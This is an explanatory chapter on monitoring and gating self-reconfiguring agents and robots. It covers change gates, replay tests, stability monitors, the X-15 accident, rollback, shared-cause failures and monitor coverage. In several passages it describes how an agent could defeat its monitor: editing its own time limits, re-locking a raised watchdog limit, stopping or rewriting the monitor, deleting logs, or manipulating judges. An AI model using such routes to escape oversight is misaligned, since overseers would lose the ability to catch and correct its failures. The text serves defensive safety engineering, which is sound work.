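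People can provide the missing reference by checking a random sample. If a reviewer checks one report in twenty and every report is wrong, the reviewer will find a wrong one after 20 reports on average, but there is about a 10% chance that 45 wrong reports go out before the reviewer picks one. Some outcomes become visible only much later, as when a customer discovers a bug months after a coding agent wrote it. The agent may have reconfigured itself many times by then, so the operator needs to store the configuration version with each piece of work to find out which change was responsible.

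## Testing a change before it is kept, and undoing it afterwards

Outcome checks find a bad change only after it has done some harm, so it is usually better to examine a change before the agent keeps it. A gate is a fixed program outside the agent that checks proposed changes and decides which to install. Its checks range from comparisons that take microseconds to test runs that take hours, so it makes sense to run the fastest first. These checks are reliable only if the agent can't edit the gate (see "What independence from the agent requires").

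### Small changes that add up

The easiest check is a permitted range. An engineer might let the warehouse robot choose any cornering speed from 0.3 to 1.25 m/s, and the gate would then reject 12 m/s, which could come from a misplaced decimal point.

Even this check can fail when the speed is "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero. This value is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a gate that rejects speeds below 0.3 or above 1.25 lets it through. Writing the gate to accept only speeds of at least 0.3 and at most 1.25 prevents this.

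The range has to cover every load. An empty robot may safely corner at 1.25 m/s, but a tall stack of boxes would topple at that speed. Engineers can therefore also limit the size of each change, for example to 1% of the current value.

Suppose the robot starts at 1 m/s and raises its cornering speed by 1% twenty times. Each change passes, but together they multiply the speed by

1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22

The robot now corners 22% faster. In a curve with a radius of 1 m, the sideways acceleration equals the square of the speed, so it rises by 49%. If the boxes topple at 1.3 m/s², they fall after the fourteenth change.

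| Changes so far | Cornering speed | Sideways acceleration | Within 1% of the last value? | Within 5% of the original value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 m/s | 1.02 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.041 m/s | 1.08 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 1.051 m/s | 1.10 m/s² | Yes | No |
| 14 | 1.149 m/s | 1.32 m/s² | Yes | No |
| 20 | 1.220 m/s | 1.49 m/s² | Yes | No |

The remedy is to measure the total change from a fixed reference, in this case the 1 m/s that engineers tested. A limit of 5% from the reference stops the robot at the fifth change. Only a person should move the reference, and only after new tests. If a program reset it to the current value every month, the speed could still rise by 80% in a year, since 1.05¹² is about 1.80.

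Several settings can also drift together. If the robot corners 5% faster and cuts the corner to a radius 5% smaller, both settings stay within their limits, but the sideways acceleration rises by 16%. The gate should therefore also calculate the acceleration and limit it directly.

A limit on the rate of change gives people time to react. At one change a day, the robot would need two weeks to reach the speed at which the boxes topple, and somebody might notice them sliding before then. The limit also stops a setting from swinging up and down by 1% every minute, which a fixed reference would not prevent.

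### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. If even one bit of the file changes, a good checksum almost certainly changes too, so the gate can detect a configuration that was damaged in storage or on its way to the robot.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses checksums in this way. The system hosts language-model agents that run for months and can move between machines, such as a laptop and a small computer next to a sensor. A model writes the agents' code while the system runs. When an agent needs a trained model on another machine, that machine compares each file with its checksum and starts the agent only once every file is present.

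A matching checksum proves that the file is the one somebody sent, but not that the file is any good. If a faulty agent calculates the checksum of its own faulty configuration, the checksum will still match. Checksums are more useful when the gate keeps a list of the checksums of tested configurations and refuses everything else.

### Running the old and new configurations side by side

A stronger test is to give the new configuration real inputs without letting it act. The old configuration stays in control, and the gate compares the two sets of outputs. This uses roughly twice the computing power and can take days.

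Wactorz runs two versions of a trained model on the same inputs. One is active, and the other, called the shadow, gives answers that nobody acts on. Operators supply the correct answers for some inputs, and the system compares the two versions on measures such as false alarms per day. A policy sets how much better the shadow must be, and over how many days and labelled inputs, before it replaces the active version. The replacement can be automatic or wait for an operator's confirmation.

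The number of inputs limits what such a trial can show. If a configuration makes no serious error in n independent decisions, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. After 3,000 independent decisions without a serious error, it could still make one in every 1,000. The warehouse robot makes 3,000 decisions in two and a half minutes, but these are far from independent because it spends that time in one or two aisles.

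Side-by-side running also works better for a model that recognizes people in camera images than for a controller, because the model's answer doesn't affect the next image. A controller's commands affect what happens next. If the new controller would steer slightly too far left in every cycle, the old one, which is still in control, keeps the robot in the middle of the aisle, and the error never grows into a collision. The gate therefore has to compare individual commands or simulate where they would have led.

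### Replaying stored cases

In replay, the new configuration acts on stored tasks whose earlier results are known. Tayebati and colleagues use replay in their Self-Healing Harness (September 2026) to decide which self-written rules an agent keeps.

The harness replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed in the way that prompted the rule, and up to two in which something worked. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several metrics, such as task completion and the correct use of tools. Let Δ be the score on replay minus the score stored when the session first took place. The harness accepts the rule if

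- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the metric the rule should improve, in at least one failed session, and
- Δ > −0.05 on every metric in every replayed session.

Suppose a rule raises the score on the original failure from 0.30 to 0.60 but lowers another session's score from 0.90 to 0.84. The harness rejects the rule because of the 0.06 drop, however large the improvement. If the second score had fallen only to 0.86, the harness would have accepted the rule.

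Tayebati and colleagues tested the harness in 16 pairs of runs, covering four models and three collections of tasks. In each pair, one agent used the harness and an otherwise identical one didn't. The harness rejected 1,062 of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed. It based 383 of these rejections on replay, including the 211 in which a rule fixed one failure but damaged something else. One drop in task completion was 0.60.

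The agents with the harness scored higher in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, with 166 tasks, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Nobody ran the same agents with every rule accepted immediately, so the gain may come from the rules themselves rather than from the gate. The harness also increased total spending by 72% and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

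#### What five replays can miss

If a rule damages one in ten of the tasks that used to work, a random sample of two successful sessions will reveal the damage only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The gate would need to test 29 sessions to detect it 95% of the time. The 211 rules are therefore only those whose conflicts this small test happened to find, and some of the accepted rules probably did damage too.

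When replay isn't possible, the harness uses a weaker forward trial. It observes the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure has stopped or its rate has fallen by at least 0.05. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. If the harness has no earlier record of the failure, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so a single session without the failure is enough for the rule to pass. A useless rule would then pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if the failure occurs at random in half of all sessions.

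The effect is visible in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks where each replay would require rebuilding the whole environment. The agents proposed 70 rules, and the harness accepted all of them.

A rule under trial is already in force, because otherwise the trial would measure nothing. The gate controls whether the agent keeps the rule permanently, but it doesn't prevent harm during the trial.

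#### A fixed rule with inputs that move

The margins are fixed at 0.05, but many of the scores come from language models that judge the agent's work. During development, these judges wrongly penalized the agent for using the harness's tools. This mistake appeared in 14% of the judges' explanations that the team sampled, and it produced 31 unjustified scores of zero. New instructions for the judges reduced the rate to 0.17% and the number of unjustified zeros to one. The same session could therefore get a different score even though the agent had not changed.

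A new judging model could cause a similar problem. If it scored everything 0.06 lower than the model that produced the stored scores, the harness would reject even harmless rules. If it scored everything 0.06 higher, a useless rule would look like an improvement, and a rule that actually lowered scores by 0.10 would pass. An operator can avoid this by freezing the judging model or by having the new one rescore the stored sessions.

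Random variation can also make the harness reject harmless rules. Five sessions with four metrics each give 20 comparisons. If noise alone had an independent 3% chance of causing a 0.05 drop in each comparison, the harness would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often repeating a replay gives the same verdict, and they acknowledge that noise may explain some of the drops. They also assume that the agent doesn't try to get round the gate, which excludes cases where it manipulates the judges or writes a rule whose harm the metrics can't detect.

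#### Seventy good rules

Each replay is compared with a stored score, a fixed reference like the robot's original cornering speed, so small losses on the same session can't add up unnoticed. Even so, one agent got worse as its active rules grew from 13 to 70 over a run on AppWorld. It scored 0.017 higher than its counterpart without the harness in the first quarter of the run, and 0.016 lower in the last quarter.

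The agent may have had too much text competing for its attention, or some rules may have contradicted others; the data are not enough to tell which. The harness also replays every stored case with all the active rules together, but it stores only sessions with a confirmed failure and checks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case. The decline was smaller than that and spread over many tasks.

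More rules don't always do harm. Another model's agent went from 10 rules to 47 on the same tasks and stayed ahead of its counterpart throughout. But a limit on the number of rules would be easy to impose, and an operator could also run a fixed set of ordinary tasks once a week and compare the average score with the first week's.

### Weights that never stop changing

A gate works only if each change can be held back and tested. Some networks adjust their weights many times a second, and each adjustment is too small and too brief to test separately. A monitor can limit how far the weights move from a reference, but this distance is a poor predictor of behaviour, because a large change in some weights may have no effect while a tiny change in others may reverse the network's decision. A monitor can instead check whether learning is stabilising.

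NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network to help keep a damaged aircraft controllable. If part of the tail jams, the numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls become wrong, and the network learns corrections to them during the flight. Williams reports flight tests of this approach on an F-15 in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*.

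Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues built a monitor for the network in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V stands for verification and validation). It uses an idea from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov that resembles measuring the energy of a ball in a bowl. If the energy never increases, a ball that starts near the bottom stays there.

Let x be the system's distance from the state in which it should settle, so that x = 0 is the bottom of the bowl. A Lyapunov function V gives one number for each state and satisfies three conditions in a region around x = 0:

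- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step

If such a function exists, the system is stable. If V always falls until x reaches 0, the system also approaches that state.

An agent that is allowed to set its own learning rate can make stable learning unstable with one change. Suppose a network has a single weight, which is wrong by x, and each learning step corrects a fraction η of that error, where η is the learning rate. The remaining error is (1 − η)x, so each step multiplies the squared error, V = x², by (1 − η)². At η = 0.2, V falls to 64% of its previous value with each step. At η = 2.1, each correction overshoots so far that V grows by 21% per step and is almost seven times as large after ten steps.

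#### A rise, and how long it lasts

The NASA network is much more complicated, so Liu and colleagues built four functions that measure different aspects of how well it represents its training data. They tested the functions on about 10 s of simulated flight, with 20 measurements per second. At measurement 100, the left stabilator (a movable surface on the tail) jammed at 3 degrees. The functions' values jumped, then fell to nearly zero within about 50 measurements, or 2.5 s. In a second test, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron, a control surface on the wing, and the values took longer to fall.

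A rise means that the network doesn't yet fit the data it is receiving. This is normal just after the aircraft has changed, but the network's output deserves little confidence until the value falls. Unstable learning looks the same at first, but the value stays high or keeps growing. "The network eventually settles" is a liveness property, so a usable alarm needs a deadline. For example, an engineer could require the functions to fall below a threshold within 5 s, provided the aircraft can fly safely without the network for that long.

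The monitor's functions suit the learning method of this type of network, so an agent that switched to another type would need new ones. The monitor also relies on the agent to report the network's internal state correctly. A low value shows only that the network fits its data, so if a sensor is stuck, the network may settle on the wrong answer while the value stays low. Liu and colleagues therefore added a separate detector for unusual inputs and outputs, fitted to 40 s of normal flight, and proposed a filter that blocks unsafe adjustments before they reach the controller.

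The evidence comes from a simulator and covers only two kinds of damage and one of the system's five networks. The four functions are only "Lyapunov-like", so a fall in their values doesn't prove stability. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) calls stability a "heuristic measure of reliability", which seems about right.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

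Self-adjusting controllers are much older than these networks. The third X-15 built, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error. High gain makes an aircraft precise, but too much makes it overcorrect and oscillate.

According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 kept the gain as high as it could without losing stability. It measured how strongly its own output was swinging at the frequencies where instability would appear, and subtracted a fixed limit:

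y = |filtered output| − limit

The controller lowered the gain if the swings exceeded the limit and raised it otherwise. This worked well on many flights, and pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with ordinary controllers.

On 15 November 1967, a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading and entered a spin about three minutes later. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

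*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller was one of several causes. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment properly, a display with two modes probably misled the pilot, and ground control kept telling him he was in good shape. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillation.

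Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in a simulation by cutting the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. The aircraft then behaved so differently from the controller's model that adjusting the gain wasn't enough. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from its spin, and an 80% loss is only one possible effect of the electrical fault.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, so its permitted range included gains that were dangerous in some conditions. Adams had switched to manual control but left the MH-96 on. Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. Relying on an overloaded pilot to switch it off was a weak safeguard. A designer today could have a separate monitor return the controller to a fixed, tested gain.

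### When a restart repeats the failure

Returning to an earlier setting also matters for agents that crash, because a restart reloads any fault saved in the configuration. Suppose such a fault makes the warehouse robot crash 5 s after each 20 s startup. Until the earlier setting is restored, the robot will restart 144 times an hour without delivering anything.

A restart counter detects the loop and can then stop the robot from loading the current configuration again. The counter has to survive each restart, so it needs its own storage that the agent can't erase.

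Many systems also wait longer before restarting after each crash. If the robot waits 10 s the first time and doubles the delay up to a maximum of an hour, it restarts about 31 times on the first day instead of 3,456. This helps if the crashes are caused by something other than the configuration, such as a network outage that ends by itself. It does not repair a bad configuration, which will fail again however long the delay.

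In Wactorz, the restart delay grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues prefer this to giving up, because a retired agent would stay down until somebody noticed. If an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz reports the failure to the user instead of restarting the agent, since another attempt would fail in the same way.

If the code compiles but keeps causing errors, Wactorz sends it to a language model for repair and stores the new version. In a demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counted the people seen by a camera and divided the total by zero once it reached 10. The agent raised three errors in four seconds. The model then rewrote the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12.

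The user had asked the agent to divide by zero, and the repaired agent no longer did so. As Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." A heartbeat would show a healthy agent even if the model had fixed the error by deleting the counter. The repair is itself a reconfiguration, so it should pass the same gate as any other change. The demonstration was a single run, and nobody has measured how often such repairs succeed.

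### Keeping a configuration that works

A rollback returns the agent to its last known good configuration instead of repairing the current one. The agent needs storage for at least two configurations. It writes the new configuration next to the old one, checks it, and only then changes a small marker that determines which one to load. If the power fails during the write, the marker still points to a complete configuration.

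Wactorz follows the same principle when it moves an agent to another machine. The first machine keeps its copy until the second confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation arrives, Wactorz tells the second machine to drop the agent and restarts it on the first.

If the robot marks a new configuration as "good" as soon as it starts, one that fills up the memory and crashes after six hours will already have replaced the last version that worked. A probation period helps if it is long enough. A configuration that crashes at random once every 10 hours on average has a 90% chance of surviving one hour and a 9% chance of surviving 24 hours.

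A configuration can start without crashing and still send goods to the wrong shelf for months, so probation should also include the alarms, described in the previous section, that are triggered by results in service. The system should keep several older versions, plus one that people have tested and no program may overwrite.

The robot should return to an older version only while it is standing still or a backup controller is driving, because reloading it also takes 2 s. A second counter should limit the number of rollbacks. If the older version also crashes, the cause may be a broken sensor, and the robot should stop and call a technician.

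### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores only what the system saved. In Tallam's experiment, the agent's memories preserved most of a change even after its original instructions were restored. A complete rollback must restore weights, settings, instructions, code and memory, all saved at the same moment. Even then, the old program may not be able to read files the new one wrote in a different format.

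Rolling back to an earlier version can also remove good changes. If the twelfth of fifteen changes was faulty, returning to version 11 discards the last three as well. The gate has to test those three again, because they passed their tests in an agent that included the faulty change. Separate text rules are easier to undo than changes to a network's weights. An operator can retire a single rule and keep the others, but nobody can reliably remove one lesson from the weights after the network has learned several more.

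Effects outside the agent remain after a change is undone. Boxes stay on the wrong shelves, a customer has read an email, and a supplier may already have shipped an unnecessary order. Other agents may have learned from the faulty results and stored them in their own configurations. If the faulty version published a password, the operator has to change it.

Until probation ends, the designer can reduce this damage by making a coding agent work on a copy of the database and holding its emails for approval. The operator can use a log of every outside action, with the version that took it, to find out which boxes to move and which customers to call.

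## What independence from the agent requires

A monitor is only useful if it still works when the agent fails. If one cause stops both, nobody gets an alarm. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as two or more items failing within a specified time because of one shared cause, making the success of the system's mission uncertain.

### How a few shared failures outweigh a good monitor

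Suppose an agent fails 0.001 times an hour, or about once in six weeks, and its monitor independently misses 1% of these failures. Undetected failures then occur 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years.

Now suppose 5% of the agent's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both run on the same computer. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006

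That is six times as many undetected failures, or one in less than two years. In general, if the agent fails λ times an hour, a share β of its failures disables the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the others, then

undetected failures per hour = λ × (β + (1 − β) × m)

| Share β that also disables the monitor | Share m missed otherwise | Undetected failures per hour | Average time between them |
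|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.000010 | 11.4 years |
| 1% | 1% | 0.000020 | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 1% | 0.000060 | 1.9 years |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.000051 | 2.2 years |

At β = 5%, a monitor that is ten times better adds only a few months to the time between undetected failures. Reducing β to 1% triples that time.

In reliability engineering, the beta factor (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Engineers normally apply it to redundant parts that they treat as interchangeable, such as two identical pressure sensors. An agent and its monitor aren't interchangeable, so β here means only the share of the agent's failures that also disable the monitor.

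Engineers can estimate β for hardware using a checklist in IEC 61508, but their answers describe the system only as it was at the time. If the agent later moves its planner to the monitor's processor because that processor is mostly idle, β rises even though nothing has broken.

Measuring β directly takes too long. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, an operator would have to observe about 60 agent failures without the monitor failing in any of them. At 0.001 failures an hour, this would take one robot almost seven years. A fleet of 100 robots would need 25 days, but only if none of them reconfigured itself in that time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures between separately written programs at the reliability that life-critical systems need.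 Designers therefore have to look for shared causes and remove them one at a time.

### What an agent and its monitor can share

| Shared | Failure this allows | Usual separation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The clock stops, and the monitor's countdown stops with the agent | An oscillator of the monitor's own |
| Power | A drop in voltage shuts down both | A separate supply, and brakes that close when power fails |
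| Processor | One crash or overload stops both | A separate processor |
| Memory | The agent fills the memory or overwrites the monitor's data | Separate memory, or hardware that blocks the agent's writes |
| Network | The outage that cuts off the agent also holds back the alarm | A separate line for alarms, and a local reaction that needs no network |
| Sensors | A frozen sensor reports a clear aisle to both | A direct sensor that only the monitor uses |
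| Stored settings | One bad edit changes the agent's pace and the monitor's limit | Settings locked at start-up |
| Permissions | The agent stops the monitor's process or deletes its records | A separate account, with no write access for the agent |
| Authors | The same misunderstanding enters both programs | Different authors, and a check that uses different information |

(A shared clock can also run fast or slow without stopping, which is the clock error in the conditions on a watchdog's time limit.)

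A reconfiguration can turn a previously harmless shared dependency into one that makes both the agent and its monitor fail. Suppose the warehouse robot's computer and the monitor's computer both draw power from the battery that drives the motors. This works for years at gentle acceleration. Then the agent learns to accelerate harder, the motors draw more current, and the voltage drops far enough to restart both computers while the robot is moving. No check of the agent's code would reveal this dependency, because it is in the wiring.

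Two different sensors may be less independent than they look. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that they can share clocks, processors, power supplies, calibration procedures and sensitivity to the same environmental conditions. A camera and a laser scanner work on different principles, but thick dust can impair both. If one routine calibrates both and the agent edits that routine, their readings may shift by the same 20 cm and still agree. The survey describes gradual faults as especially difficult because the readings remain plausible while the safety margin shrinks. A bumper switch wired directly to the brakes needs no calibration, but it reacts only on contact.

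The agent and the monitor often run on the same server. If a coding agent starts a job that uses up the memory, the operating system may terminate the monitor to free some. Reserving memory for the monitor prevents this, but a crash of the operating system still stops both. A monitor on another machine keeps running and can report that the agent's server has stopped responding.

### Settings and permissions

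Agents with write access to their own time limits have changed them, so the limits belong where the agent cannot write.

In a small controller, start-up code can write the watchdog's settings and then lock them, after which the hardware ignores further changes until the next reset. But an agent that can edit the start-up code could raise the watchdog's limit and cause a reset, which would lock the new limit in place. The start-up code therefore needs storage that the agent can't write to. Locking also makes legitimate changes slower, since a person has to install the new limit and restart the robot. That delay is acceptable because the limit should rarely change.

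An agent on a server may be able to interfere with its monitor even without write access to the monitor's own files. The monitor may load a shared library that the agent can update, or start from a schedule that the agent can edit. The agent might also have permission to create an account that can change the monitor. An operator can check for this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to stop the monitor, change its limit and delete its log. All three attempts should fail, and the operator needs to repeat them whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission.

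### Separately written programs that fail together

Even with separate hardware and strict permissions, the agent's program and the monitor's program may contain the same mistake. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on N-version programming, in which several programmers each write a version of the same program and a vote among the versions' outputs hides individual errors. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

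Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared every result with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

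Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of tests with joint failures to expect if the programs had failed independently.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Three points do so if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did. Instead of blaming the specification, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently get the same parts wrong.

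#### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language, and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote compares results, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. They found no test of independence in the published results of the six-language experiment. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion as theirs and whose team included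 one of the critics.

The reply is convincing on independence. The critics were right that a short program written by students is a limited test, but the original paper had already restricted its conclusion to this one problem, and it did not claim that voting is useless. According to the reply, single programs failed on an average of 700 tests in a million, and voting groups of three failed on 40. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the groups would have failed on only one or two.

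#### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed in the million tests that followed. Among the other 21, programs failed together on 429 tests. About 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

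Most of the failures came from two similar conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle is far larger than the second. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

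Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, several now fairly old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure fell below 30%. Varying the model's instructions made hardly any difference. Programs also shared failures more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a monitor is most needed.

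These results don't give a value of β for an agent and its monitor, which do different jobs. A small monitor offers fewer places for a shared mistake than a second copy of the whole program. But both programs usually start from the same requirements. Suppose the requirement is that the robot must stay 1 m away from people, and one model writes both the planner and the distance check. If it measures from the robot's centre in both, and the robot's edge is 40 cm from its centre, the robot can pass a person at 60 cm without an alarm. Asking another model to write the check may help, but a test with a dummy and a tape measure is more reliable. (The checks that agents wrote for their own programs had a different weakness, since many never gave a verdict.)

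### A driver that improves while its monitor gets worse

Even a monitor that shares nothing with the agent and has not changed can become less effective, because its coverage (the share of the agent's failures that it catches) depends on which failures the agent produces.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network learned to drive by trial and error, and the team saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used fixed rules and its own laser scanner, and braked when an obstacle was too close for the car's speed.

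Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each drive ended when the car crashed or arrived. The team then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor running. In the last two seconds before a crash, an alarm could apply the brakes, and the team checked whether this prevented the collision.

| Traffic | Version of the driver | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
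|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Light | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Light | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5, the last version, drove best, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less often than version 2 when both ran alone, but 18% more often when both ran with the monitor. The same reversal appeared at all four traffic levels, though it was sometimes smaller. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on version 2 and assumed it was the same for version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

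These were poor drivers from a single training run, and the replays left out any crashes that needless braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is.

#### Why coverage belongs to one version

Suppose the warehouse robot would have 100 collisions in a year without its monitor, 80 from the front and 20 from the side. The monitor prevents 90% of frontal collisions but only 20% of side ones, because its sensor points forwards. It therefore prevents 72 frontal collisions and 4 side ones, so its coverage is 76%.

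The agent then learns to look ahead more carefully, and only 10 frontal collisions remain. The monitor prevents 9 + 4 = 13 of the 30 total collisions, so its coverage falls to 43%. The robot is still safer, with 17 collisions instead of 24. But if the agent also starts to cut corners and side collisions rise to 35, the monitor prevents 16 of 45, which leaves 29 collisions, more than the 24 before the agent improved.

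| Version | Frontal | Side | Coverage | Collisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Looks ahead | 10 | 20 | 43% | 17 |
| Looks ahead, cuts corners | 10 | 35 | 36% | 29 |

Training on the monitor's alarms could strengthen this effect, because the agent would learn to avoid the failures that the monitor catches and get no signal about the ones it misses. Terrosi and colleagues raise this as an open question. They conclude that engineers must assess the driver and the monitor together after every change, which is far more work than assessing each once.

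Engineers can reduce the work by measuring coverage separately for each kind of failure. The figures of 90% and 20% stay useful as long as collisions of each kind remain similar to those measured, and the designer can tell from the lower figure that overall coverage will fall if the agent shifts towards side collisions. A new kind of failure, such as dropping a box, needs a new measurement. A monitor derived from a proof is less vulnerable to changes in how the agent fails, as long as the proof's assumptions still hold.

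### Testing the monitor itself

The most direct way to find out whether a silent monitor still works is to cause a fault on purpose. An operator can disconnect the service signal, send a speed command above the limit or freeze a sensor reading, and check that the alarm comes in time. The test should cover the whole path from the sensor to the brakes, because a monitor can log an alarm even when the wire to the brakes has come loose.

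The interval between tests determines how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. Suppose a monitor breaks silently once in 10,000 hours on average, and each test finds every such fault. When a test finds a fault, the monitor has been out of action for half an interval on average.

| Interval between tests | Share of time without a working monitor |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.12% |
| One week | 0.84% |
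| One month | About 3.6% |

A monitor that misses 1% of failures when it works would therefore miss almost 2% if it is tested weekly, and more than 4% if it is tested monthly. If it is never tested, there is a 58% chance that it will break within a year.

Testing the monitor can leave the robot unprotected, because technicians may switch off the automatic reset while they work and forget to switch it back on. A test mode that ends automatically after ten minutes prevents this. Something other than the agent must start the test and judge the result, because an agent that reports on its own monitor has the same weakness as one that reports its own progress. The test should also include healthy signals, since a monitor that raises an alarm at everything would pass a test that contains only faults.

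Between tests, the monitor can send a heartbeat to another device. That device must raise an alarm if the heartbeat stops, because a monitor that has lost power can't report it. The heartbeat should come from the routine that does the checking, just as an agent's heartbeat should come from the routine that does the agent's actual work.

A device that monitors another device can fail too, and so can a third added to monitor it. Each new device also brings false alarms. If each one stops the robot needlessly once a year, a chain of five causes five needless stops a year. The chain has to end in a device that is simple enough for people to test completely and whose likely failures lead to a safe state.

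In the warehouse robot, this could be a spring that presses the brakes shut and a magnet that holds them open. The monitor has to keep supplying current to the magnet through a relay. If the monitor crashes, the wire breaks or the battery fails, the current stops and the spring closes the brakes, without any software having to detect the fault. The one dangerous fault that remains is that the relay's contacts can weld together and keep the current flowing. Two relays in series reduce this risk if a start-up test opens each one separately. If the test only opened both together, one welded relay could go unnoticed for years.

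A coding agent can have a similar arrangement, in which its access to the company's files expires after ten minutes unless the monitor renews it. If the monitor stops, the agent loses access within ten minutes, even if nobody receives an alarm. The file server must enforce the expiry by its own clock, and the agent must be unable to renew its own access. An operator can test this by stopping the monitor and waiting ten minutes. As with the brakes, the design works only if stopping the agent is safe.
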